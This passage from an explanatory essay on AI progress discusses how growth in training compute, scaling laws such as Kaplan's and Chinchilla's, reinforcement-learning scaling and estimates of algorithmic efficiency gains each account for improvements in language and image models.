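| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion |
| LLaMA-65B | February 2023 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.9 trillion |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion |

Text used twice in training counts twice here, so the last column is an upper limit on the size of the training set. Between GPT-3 and the largest Llama 3.1, tokens rose 53-fold and parameters 2.3-fold. Multiplied together, these increases account for the 120-fold rise in compute. Most of the extra computing power therefore went into training on more text.

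Treating more data and more compute as separate causes of progress in language models is misleading, because training a model on fifty times as much text takes fifty times the compute, and extra compute would have helped much less without more text to train on. This link holds only for pre-training. When a developer post-trains a model heavily with reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes into generating practice answers, as it went into simulated games for AlphaGo Zero.

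### The hardware lottery

Growth in computing power helps some methods more than others. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning, which failed to win out for decades because the available chips and software did not suit it, and succeeded once they did.

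An ordinary processor does a neural network's multiplications a few at a time and passes all the data through a single channel to memory, so it spends much of its time waiting. In the early 1980s, researchers pointed out that neural networks would need machines that do many calculations at once, and several groups built special chips for them. But ordinary processors improved so quickly under Moore's law that they had often caught up by the time a special chip was ready, and there was no consumer market to fund another attempt. Other parallel machines of the period, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited the rule-based AI then in fashion.

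Hooker argues that GPUs solved the problem by accident, because video games had created the consumer market that the special chips lacked. She notes that Google's cat network used 16,000 processor cores in 2012, and that a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Hooker thinks the hardware lottery continues because companies now design chips around networks that are already commercially successful. She points to capsule networks, which are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors, but their performance drops sharply on GPUs and Google's AI chips. An unusual idea therefore has to beat the standard one while running much more slowly.

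This account convincingly explains why methods from the 1980s had to wait. The records above fit this, since compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law until 2010 and far faster afterwards. The account is less convincing on why deep learning beat its rivals. AlexNet easily beat the University of Amsterdam's support vector machine, which had the same kind of chip and the same images, so its win came from making better use of them and not just from luck.

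Hooker does not show that a better idea lost. She takes no position on whether capsule networks would have been an improvement, and she acknowledges that it is hard to tell how an idea would have done on different hardware. She has good reason to suspect that such ideas exist, but her only confirmed example is deep learning, which eventually won.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also direct the design of hardware, and can write software for new kinds of chip before these are common. Google and others began making chips for neural networks after the networks had proved useful, so the fit between method and hardware was accidental in 2012 but largely deliberate a few years later. Hardware can also speed up a field even if it happens to favour a second-best method. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) notes that suitable hardware concentrates effort on whatever can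 already be made to work. If thousands of people improve the same kind of network on the same kind of chip, they can all use each other's improvements.

### Did the money come before the results?

Compute and ability both rose steeply after 2012, but so did the number of researchers, the amount of shared code and the price of Nvidia shares. Any two series that rise steadily will be closely correlated. *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, from the research group AI Impacts, made this point soon after OpenAI's estimate came out. Its example was drug research, where spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has stayed about the same. It also noted that OpenAI's figures covered only the best-funded projects, which matters if progress depends on what a typical good researcher can afford. It concluded that people should not be too quick to expect dramatically more capable systems.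 GPT-3 arrived within two years and counted against this forecast, but the reasoning was sound, because rising inputs alone could not show whether AI would turn out like drug research.

Successful models also attracted investment. The computing power of new AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and later models ran on capacity that the popularity of earlier ones had helped to finance. A chart of spending against ability would look much the same if better methods had produced every gain in ability and investors had simply rewarded those gains. The lists of systems are also biased, because they usually include systems that were influential. Expensive models that disappointed are less likely to appear, which makes compute look like a more reliable route to success than it was.

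The records are more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming them. Cheaper chips cannot be the main reason training compute grew, because performance per dollar improved far too slowly. AlexNet cannot have started the growth, because it was already under way in 2010. Compute was not enough by itself either, since Google's cat network used more of it than AlexNet but changed the field much less. To measure how much the extra compute contributed, researchers have to train the same kind of model at many sizes and keep everything else fixed.

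## Experiments on how performance rises with scale

In a scaling experiment, researchers train many models of one design, varying only their size, training data or training compute, and fit a curve to the models' errors. If the curve is smooth, researchers can extend it to forecast the error of a model that nobody has trained yet. Experiments since 2017 have found smooth curves in most cases tested, but they have also found that each further gain requires far more model size, data or compute than the last.

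Most of these experiments use language models, which learn by predicting the next token of a text. The error on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. It is 0 if that probability was 1, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. The average error over a long text is called the loss. Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because a sentence that begins "She opened the" can continue in many ways. This remaining loss is called the irreducible error.

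### Baidu's 50 years of GPU time

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu ran experiments in four fields. They trained recent networks on 0.1% of a data set, then 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, and at each step searched for the model size that did best on held-out data. The work took about 50 years of GPU time. In every field the error followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage.

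| Task | Exponent | Fall in error when the data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 4% |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | 6% |
| Translating German to English | 0.128 | 8% |
| Recognising speech | 0.299 | 19% |
| Naming objects in ImageNet (top-1) | 0.309 | 19% |

The power law needs a minimum of data. With fewer than about 25 photographs per category, the image networks did little better than guess.

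Different designs for the same task improved at nearly the same rate. An LSTM and a newer recurrent network had nearly identical exponents on text, and giving the LSTM four layers instead of two made it about 1.5% worse without changing its exponent. Hestness and colleagues concluded that a better design lowers the error curve but does not make it steeper. They recommended more data and computation as a lower-risk route to progress than searching for new designs, which often depended on "unreliable epiphany". They did not test the Transformer, which had just appeared.

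### The formula and what it costs to halve the error

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), working mainly at OpenAI, tested how performance rises with scale. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss fell as a power law in model size, data and compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. Doubling the parameters lowered the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered, and a model with 6 very wide layers had a loss within 3% of one with 48 narrower layers. Developers could therefore expect gains from spending more on a design they already had.

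Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, carried the experiment further at DeepMind, with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three ways of analysing the results was to fit the formula

error = E + A/N^p + B/D^q

where E is the irreducible error, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The second term is the penalty for a model that is too small, and the third is the penalty for too little training. Since training compute is about 6 × N × D, a larger model leaves room for less text, and for each budget one split makes the two penalties together as small as possible. At the best split the formula reduces to

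error = E + a × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. The exponent α is the product of p and q divided by their sum. Hoffmann's fit has p = 0.34 and q = 0.28, so α is about 0.154.

Halving the reducible part of the error, a × C^(−α), takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. With α = 0.154, that is about 90 times. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured α = 0.093 for their own Transformers in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which raises the factor to about 1,700. A second halving multiplies compute by the same factor as the first, for a total of about 8,100 times with α = 0.154 and 3 million with α = 0.093. At the recent growth of frontier training compute, about fivefold a year, a single halving takes roughly three years with the higher α and nearly five with the lower.

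If the reducible error falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises by a factor of about 1.65. The model makes such a prediction for every token it writes, so small improvements add up over a long answer.

### Why the exponents differ

The gap between 90 and 1,700 partly reflects differences in data and tokenizers (programs that cut text into tokens). Gundlach and colleagues used the same tokenizer as *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) and slightly different data. Their exponent of 0.093 falls within that paper's range of 0.092 to 0.106. Hoffmann's group used a different tokenizer and different data. The tokenizer and the data both affect how predictable the next token is, so the exponents do not measure quite the same thing.

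Researchers cannot observe the irreducible error, so they have to estimate it along with everything else, and leaving it out lowers the fitted exponent. Kaplan and colleagues left it out, and their exponent for compute was only about 0.05. If the true irreducible error is 2, the reducible error is also 2, and α is 0.154, ten times the compute cuts the reducible part to 1.4 and the total from 4 to 3.4. A curve fitted without the irreducible term would then have an exponent of about 0.07, less than half the true one. Pearce and Song (2024) simulated this more carefully in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They started from Hoffmann's formula, used Kaplan's small models and way of counting compute, left out the irreducible term, and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

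The same training runs can yield different exponents. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) found faults in Hoffmann's original fit, reconstructed part of the data and refitted the formula. This raised α from 0.155 to 0.178, which means that halving the error takes about 50 times the compute instead of about 90. The formula may also change. *Skaling* (2026) combines Hoffmann's version with Kaplan's, and on two collections of training runs it predicts the error of unseen runs better than Hoffmann's does. The smooth fall in error is therefore much better established than its exact slope, which matters a great deal when extending a curve over several factors of ten.

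### A larger model or more text?

Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. By their scaling law, with ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, and by 2021 they were training models with 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, all on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found instead that model size and training data should grow at the same rate, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large.

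Hoffmann's group tested this with a single comparison. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. The group used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, compared with 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for the earlier GPT-3. In 2021, forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early.

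Hoffmann's group blamed the disagreement on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every model, so short runs stopped before the rate had come down. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs, starting with settings like Kaplan's and correcting them one at a time. The table gives the exponent for model size on one of their two data sets. An exponent of 0.5 means that model size and data should grow in the same proportion.

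| Setting | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's settings | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the network's last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Fitting the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the other training settings to each size | 0.50 |

Hoffmann's explanation accounts for very little. The largest correction comes from the last layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan's group left this layer out of their parameter count. The omission hardly matters for a large model, but the layer can make up most of a tiny one. Suppose it holds 90% of a model with 1 million parameters and 10% of one with 100 million. The real sizes differ by a factor of 100, but the counted sizes, 0.1 million and 90 million, differ by a factor of 900. If the data also grew 100-fold, the true exponent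 is 0.5 and the counted one is about 0.6.

The warm-up, a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually, lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model in Kaplan's study. Small models needed fewer tokens than that for their whole training, so the warm-up made them read extra text. As a result, models with larger compute budgets seemed to need little more data than small ones, and the extra compute seemed better used to make models larger.

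Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They took Hoffmann's formula, counted parameters as Kaplan had over the sizes he had used, and obtained an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to his published 0.73. They attributed most of the gap to how Kaplan counted parameters. Porian's group needed two more corrections, but it was explaining Kaplan's raw figure of 0.88, before he adjusted it for batch size. All these errors shrink as models grow, but Kaplan had measured the exponent mainly on small models, where the errors were large, and developers then applied it to models a hundred times bigger than his largest.

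*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the original method in several ways and confirmed Hoffmann's rule. Developers still depart from it deliberately, because it minimises the compute used in training and ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A smaller model trained on more text than the rule calls for takes less compute to run, and Porian and colleagues call this practice increasingly common for medium-sized models. Even the largest Llama 3.1 model was trained on about 38 tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20.

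### Scale as a plan for investment

The year before Kaplan's paper, the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton made a broader case for computation in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods of search and learning then overtake those programs as computation gets cheaper. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision. The essay is persuasive as history, but it is easy to read too much into it. Sutton chose fields in which methods that relied on computation had already succeeded, and AlexNet's convolutional layers contain a good deal of human knowledge about images. He also didn't estimate how much a given amount of computation would improve performance.

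Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, as Hoffmann and colleagues point out, so they need to choose its settings in advance. With scaling laws, a company can train cheap models, fit a curve to their errors, and forecast the error of an expensive model before deciding whether to pay for it. Porian's group tried this on a small scale. It used its curves to choose the settings for a model with 901 million parameters, trained the model once, and found that its error fell on the predicted line.

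OpenAI's GPT-3 experiments tested whether lower error would also bring useful abilities. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) shows that their average accuracy on 42 benchmarks rose with size, and rose fastest when the prompt contained a few worked examples. The largest model beat specially trained systems on some tasks but not all. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop on GPT-3 where participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling, and several expected the trend to continue in much larger models. GPT-3 used its compute inefficiently by Hoffmann's later standard, which makes the result more impressive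 as evidence for scale.

These experiments shaped the spending that followed. Porian and colleagues write that Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, and Hoffmann's group traces the race to larger models to Kaplan's paper. But training compute had been growing about fourfold a year since 2010, long before anyone had a scaling formula for language models. The laws are better seen as a reason to keep spending when bills reached millions of dollars, and as a guide to what to buy.

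In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on both AlexNet and GPT-3, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and predicted that another age of research would begin around 2026. He thought that a further hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. The division reflects a real change in what leading laboratories thought was holding them back. It fits the records less well, since compute grew nearly as fast in the first age as in the second, and the second included methodological discoveries such as Hoffmann's. Sutskever also had a stake in the forecast, because he had left OpenAI to found a company that could not match its rivals' spending. Frontier training compute has kept growing through 2026, and models have improved faster than before, so the new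 age of research has at least not replaced scaling.

### What lower error on text leaves out

The formula predicts only how well a model guesses the next token, while people care about other abilities. Porian and colleagues call this a broad limitation of the approach. Most of the abilities that made GPT-3 interesting do not appear in models of the size they trained, so researchers can use small experiments to forecast a large model's loss but not what it will be able to do.

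Smooth gains can also look sudden on tasks with many steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time solves about 11% of such problems. At 90% per step it solves 35%, and at 99% it solves 90%. It might be hard to predict from the loss which tasks are about to become possible.

A lower loss does not help equally on every task. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects but did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. Hoffmann's group also warned that Chinchilla, which was trained on four times as much text, may have seen more of the test material, so they gave less weight to its scores on predicting text. A comparison of two large models is weak evidence for a general rule about abilities, however good the fit to the 400 smaller models.

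### Scaling reward and thinking time

Reasoning models added two ways to use compute that the scaling formula for pre-training does not cover. Developers can train a model longer with reinforcement learning, and they can let the finished model work longer on each answer.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question, most of it on a model with 8 billion parameters that practised mathematics problems with checkable answers. The share of problems it solved followed an S-shaped curve:

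gain = highest possible gain ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for training by reward, M is the amount that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1 and M is 1,000 GPU-hours, then 1,000 GPU-hours give 50% of the possible gain, 10,000 give 91% and 100,000 give 99%. For a given model and set of problems, more compute soon adds almost nothing.

The ceiling depends on the method, sometimes on a small detail. When Khatri and colleagues stored the numbers in the network's last layer more precisely, the estimated ceiling rose from 52% to 61% of problems. They also found that some methods that led on a small budget fell behind on a large one, and cited Sutton's lesson in support of choosing methods by their fitted curves. To test the forecasts, they fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued the run to 100,000. The results followed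 the prediction closely, but the forecast covered only a doubling of compute, much less than the jumps developers have made in pre-training.

Later work is more cautious. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-shaped formula and a simpler one, and found that how well these forecast performance later in training depended on the mix of training problems and the field tested. They also found that after the same mathematics training, a Qwen model and a Gemma model both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found more regularity outside language models, where the best model size and training settings followed power laws in compute.

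The compute used for reinforcement learning could grow very quickly at first because it started as a small share of the total. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used 100,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning stage of its R1-Zero model, 3.75% of what pre-training had taken. Using ten times as much for that stage would have increased total compute by only about a third, while using a hundred times as much would have more than quadrupled it.

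In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the gains from training by reward with those from giving models more time to think. Using benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimated that matching the gain from 100 times more computation at the time of answering takes about 10,000 times more training by reward. He concluded that such increases in training will soon be impractical, and that most further gains from this approach will need longer and costlier answers. Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the data on training by reward are limited, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast.

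Epoch AI is right that Ord's figure of 10,000 is rough, since it comes from a few models by one company. Khatri's curves independently support his broader point about diminishing returns, because they flatten for any fixed model and set of problems. But Khatri's group also found that a larger model reached a substantially higher maximum performance, so a developer who finds that more reinforcement learning no longer helps can go back to increasing model size.

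## Statistical estimates of how much better methods contributed

Scaling experiments keep the method fixed and vary the compute. After 2012, developers changed both at once, so scaling curves alone can't show how much of the progress came from better methods. Several groups have estimated that share from models that others had already published.

These groups combine algorithmic progress with growth in computing power in a measure called effective compute, which is the compute used multiplied by the efficiency gain. If a developer uses 50 times as much compute as before and better methods make each operation four times as productive, effective compute rises 200-fold.

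Researchers can estimate the efficiency gain in two ways. They can pick a score and track the least compute needed to reach it each year. Or they can fit a scaling law with an added time trend to many models with different scores and budgets, so that the formula predicts a better score for a later model than for an earlier one of the same size. The trend then represents everything that improved over time.

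### Matching AlexNet with less compute

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown (2020) used public code to train well-known image networks on ImageNet. They counted the operations each network needed to match the 79.1% top-5 accuracy that AlexNet reached when they trained it. The table shows how many times fewer operations each network needed than AlexNet.

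| Network | Year | Saving in passes through the data | Saving in compute per pass | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

A 44-fold reduction in seven years means the compute needed halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

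The figure of 44 depends on some small choices. Hernandez and Brown lowered the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps, which alone often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. The original AlexNet also trained for longer than it needed to, coming within a fraction of a point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. Measured against that shorter run, the saving would be 30-fold.

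Hernandez and Brown nevertheless think that 44 is probably too low. Their method counts only improvements made after somebody has reached the score, so it leaves out any compute AlexNet saved compared with earlier methods. They guess that scaling up a game-playing network from 2013 until it matched AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute as AlphaGo did. Progress also looked faster in translation, where the Transformer matched a 2014 system three years later with 61 times less compute.

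They then multiplied their 25-fold saving up to 2018 by OpenAI's estimate that the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and concluded that effective compute had risen 7.5 million times in six years. The weakness of the 300,000-fold estimate also affects this result. Epoch AI's later figure for AlphaGo Zero would put the growth in compute at about 1,400-fold and in effective compute at about 35,000-fold, but it may leave out the program's simulated games.

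### Dividing the credit in image recognition

The choice of target score can matter more than any of this. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated from a fitted formula that the compute needed for 60% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved about every three weeks. An old design may need almost unlimited compute to reach a modern score, so a hard target makes better methods look responsible for nearly all the progress. Older designs can reach an easy target with more compute, so methods then seem to matter less.

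Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a scaling law with a time trend to more than a hundred published ImageNet networks. In their formula, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped factors. One rises with training compute and the other with the number of training images, and both also rise with the calendar year. In the compute factor, the coefficient was 0.159 for a year and 0.154 for the natural logarithm of compute. A year of progress therefore raised this factor as much as adding 0.159 ÷ 0.154, or 1.03, to the logarithm of compute, which means multiplying compute by 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed to keep the factor at the same level halves every eight months. Refitting the formula to many resampled versions of the data gave an average halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

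They also wanted to estimate how much of the accuracy gain between two networks came from each cause, which is difficult because the causes interact. Suppose a network scores 55% with old methods and a small compute budget, 65% if only the budget rises, 70% if only the methods improve, and 85% with both. If the budget rises first, compute accounts for 10 points and methods for 20. If the methods improve first, each accounts for 15. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages these contributions over all possible orders. Here it attributes 12.5 of the 30 points (42%) to compute and the other 58% to methods. With three causes (compute, data and methods), there are six orders to average.

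| Comparison | Methods | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet → ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | same images |
| AlexNet → BiT-L | 41% | 47% | 12% |
| ResNet-50 → BiT-L | 31% | 47% | 22% |
| ResNeXt-101 → BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |

*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, the summary that Erdil and Besiroglu published with the paper, rounds the overall result to 45% for compute, 45% for methods and 10% for data. Methods explain most of the early gains, when networks were still training on the same 1.2 million photographs, but a quarter to a third of the later ones, when budgets and data sets were growing quickly. The shares are also a poor guide to what would have happened without one of the causes, because better methods were more useful to people who had the compute to use them.

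### Twenty-two thousand times less compute for text

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for language models. They collected more than 400 models and had enough information to use 231. They measured performance by the loss on three standard collections of text, two of them taken from Wikipedia. They used Hoffmann's formula but replaced the numbers of parameters and training tokens with "effective" numbers that grow by a constant percentage each year. In the formula, a later model is thus equivalent to an older one with more parameters and more training text.

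They compared around 90 versions of the formula by hiding some models and predicting their scores from the rest. Pooling the results, they found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. Halving every eight months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.83 each year, and the interval corresponds to yearly factors from 1.5 to 64. An earlier version from March 2024 gave nearly the same central estimate, with a narrower interval of 5 to 14 months.

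The best-known number from the study is a total gain of about 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014, the date of the earliest model with known training compute, to 2023. This total uses the unrounded halving time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 halvings in nine years. With a halving time of exactly eight months, or a gain of 2.83 times a year, the total would be about 11,600-fold, so rounding the halving time cuts the total nearly in half.

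The uncertainty is far larger than that. Over nine years, halving every 22 months gives a 30-fold gain, while halving every two months gives a gain of about 18 quadrillion-fold. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the fast end and point out that they observed no gain of even 10,000-fold in their data. When they directly compared models with nearly the same loss, the compute needed halved every 11.7 months in one group and every 16.6 months in another. Both rates fall inside the interval, and over nine years they would give gains of about 600-fold and 90-fold.

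Ho and colleagues estimate that training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, which together with better methods raised effective compute 22 billion times. In factors of ten, compute supplied six of the 10.3 and methods the other 4.3, or 42%. If compute had doubled every six months, the rate they cite, it would have grown only 260,000-fold, but its share would be just two or three points lower. A Shapley analysis, which divides the fall in loss between particular models among its causes, gives methods a smaller share, between 5% and 40%. They credit methods with about 24% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and 7% from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-3. Besiroglu told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that methods had probably kept improving at a steady rate and only looked less important because compute had sped up.

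They also estimated the value of the Transformer by allowing Transformers a lower error in the formula than other networks of the same size and date. This gave a compute-equivalent gain of 9.6 (90% interval 4.3 to 34.5), or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Using a single number for the whole period assumes that an improvement is worth the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues warned is doubtful. By Gundlach and colleagues' measurements, the gain could be as small as 20-fold for a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) explains how a time trend can then mislead. If developers had switched to the Transformer in 2018 and changed nothing else until 2025, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at 2025 budgets than at 2018 ones, the fitted trend would show a further tenfold improvement in methods over those seven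 years, even though methods had not changed since the switch.

### Whitfill's objection

The time trend also treats all developers in a given year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could bias the result badly. Some laboratories have better methods than others, and a laboratory learns how good its methods are from small experiments before it decides how much compute and data to use. The size of a model may therefore be related to differences in methods that the formula leaves out.

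Estimating how much data a year of progress replaces requires first estimating how much extra data reduces error. If the laboratories with the most data also have the best methods, the fit attributes the effect of both to data, and the estimate for a year of progress is too low. Suppose that ten times the data really cuts the error by 20%, and that a year of better methods cuts it by 10%. The year is then equivalent to about tripling the data. If the fit instead shows ten times the data cutting the error by 30%, the year appears equivalent to only about doubling it.

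Estimates of how much better methods contributed can also be too high. A laboratory with excellent methods may beat its rivals with a modest data set and see no reason to spend more, while one with weaker methods compensates by using more data. Large data sets then look less useful than they are. If ten times the data seems to cut the error by only 10%, a year of better methods that also cuts it by 10% looks equivalent to ten times the data.

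Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dates and data set sizes from the language model study, with true progress set at 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that the size of these errors depends on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

Whitfill's evidence about the real direction of the error is one comparison. In experiments that hold the method fixed, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but in Ho and colleagues' fit it is 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly trend divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small could make progress look nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument.

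The full factor of nine is hard to believe. It would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold in nine years, much less than suggested by direct comparisons of models with equal loss, which don't use the exponent. There are other explanations for the low exponent. Ho and colleagues think it reflects the range of sizes in their data, most of which lie where Kaplan's and Hoffmann's laws have similar slopes. It could also come from leaving out the irreducible error, which lowers fitted exponents. Ho and colleagues got similar exponents when they included that error, but their data barely constrain it. If the omission does explain the low exponent, its effect on the estimated gain is limited, because it shrinks the apparent effects of more data and of a later date in the same proportion, leaving their ratio about the same.

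So Whitfill has shown that the estimate could be wrong by a large factor in either direction, but not that it is nine times too high. To get a better estimate, he suggests assigning methods or compute at random in experiments, or finding something that changed laboratories' compute without changing their methods.

### Three times a year or ten?

Ho accepted much of this. In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, he called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper. He also said Whitfill had found a bug in the paper's code, though fixing it barely changed the numbers. But his new best guess is faster than the old estimate. He thinks the compute needed for a given ability now falls about tenfold each year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, though he says this guess is rough and might change.

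The new figure is higher partly because it covers more. The 2024 study's data ended in 2023, and it measured only how well a pre-trained model predicts text. Ho now includes post-training and uses scores on tests of ability. He cites estimates by several groups, most of them between 3- and 20-fold improvement a year. He also compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used about the same training compute and did far better on the MMLU exam questions. That comparison gives only a 2- to 5-fold improvement a year.

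Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a still higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute needed to reach various scores on an index of benchmarks between 2023 and 2025. Across the scores, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year and a weighted average of about 60. Scher expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

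Scher calls this a catch-up rate, meaning how quickly developers can reproduce an ability that somebody already has. The frontier rate is how much further the leading developers could get on a fixed budget with better methods. Catching up can be much easier, because a follower can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and needed 3% of the training compute. That counts as a gain of about 33-fold in algorithmic progress, but it would not have helped anyone build a better model than the original.

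The catch-up figures are also very noisy, since each may depend on only two or three models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out that, taken literally, this is a fivefold improvement per month, or a 244-million-fold improvement per year. Critics objected that Scher's lines started from models like Grok 3, whose developers had used huge budgets to make up for weaker methods. When Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16.

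| Estimate | What it measures | Halving time | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 16 months | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | ImageNet accuracy, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 2.5× (1.4 to 8) |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on text, 2012–2023 | 8 months | 2.8× (1.5 to 64) |
| MIRI | Catching up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 2 to 3 months | 16× to 60× |
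| Ho in Epoch AI's newsletter | Best guess for all of training, 2026 | 3.6 months | 10× (2 to 50) |

These rates can all be roughly right, because they measure different things, but the choice between them changes how much progress is attributed to compute. Frontier training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, compute accounts for 61% of the growth in effective compute. If they improve tenfold, its share is 41%. The higher figure is imperfect evidence that methods now matter more than compute, because some of its sources include distillation and developers tune newer models harder for the benchmarks that researchers score them on.

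### Better methods or better data

The estimates for text have a further problem, which a larger collection of models would not solve. A time trend includes the effects of everything that changed from year to year, including the training text as well as the methods. Suppose one developer needs 300 billion tokens to reach some loss in 2020 and another needs 100 billion to reach the same loss in 2023. The later network may learn more from each token, or the later developer may have filtered out low-quality text. The formula contains the number of tokens but not their quality, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

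Ho and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their figure covers improvements in methods and data together. Their published fit is weak evidence for the second explanation. In that fit, almost all of the progress comes from better use of data and almost none from better use of parameters, but Ho later reported in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure can reverse this result, although the total is stable.

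Hernandez and Brown's estimate largely avoids the problem because every network they compared trained on the same photographs. The 44-fold reduction in training compute they found is therefore the clearest evidence that methods improved, though it concerns an easy target in image recognition and ends in 2019.

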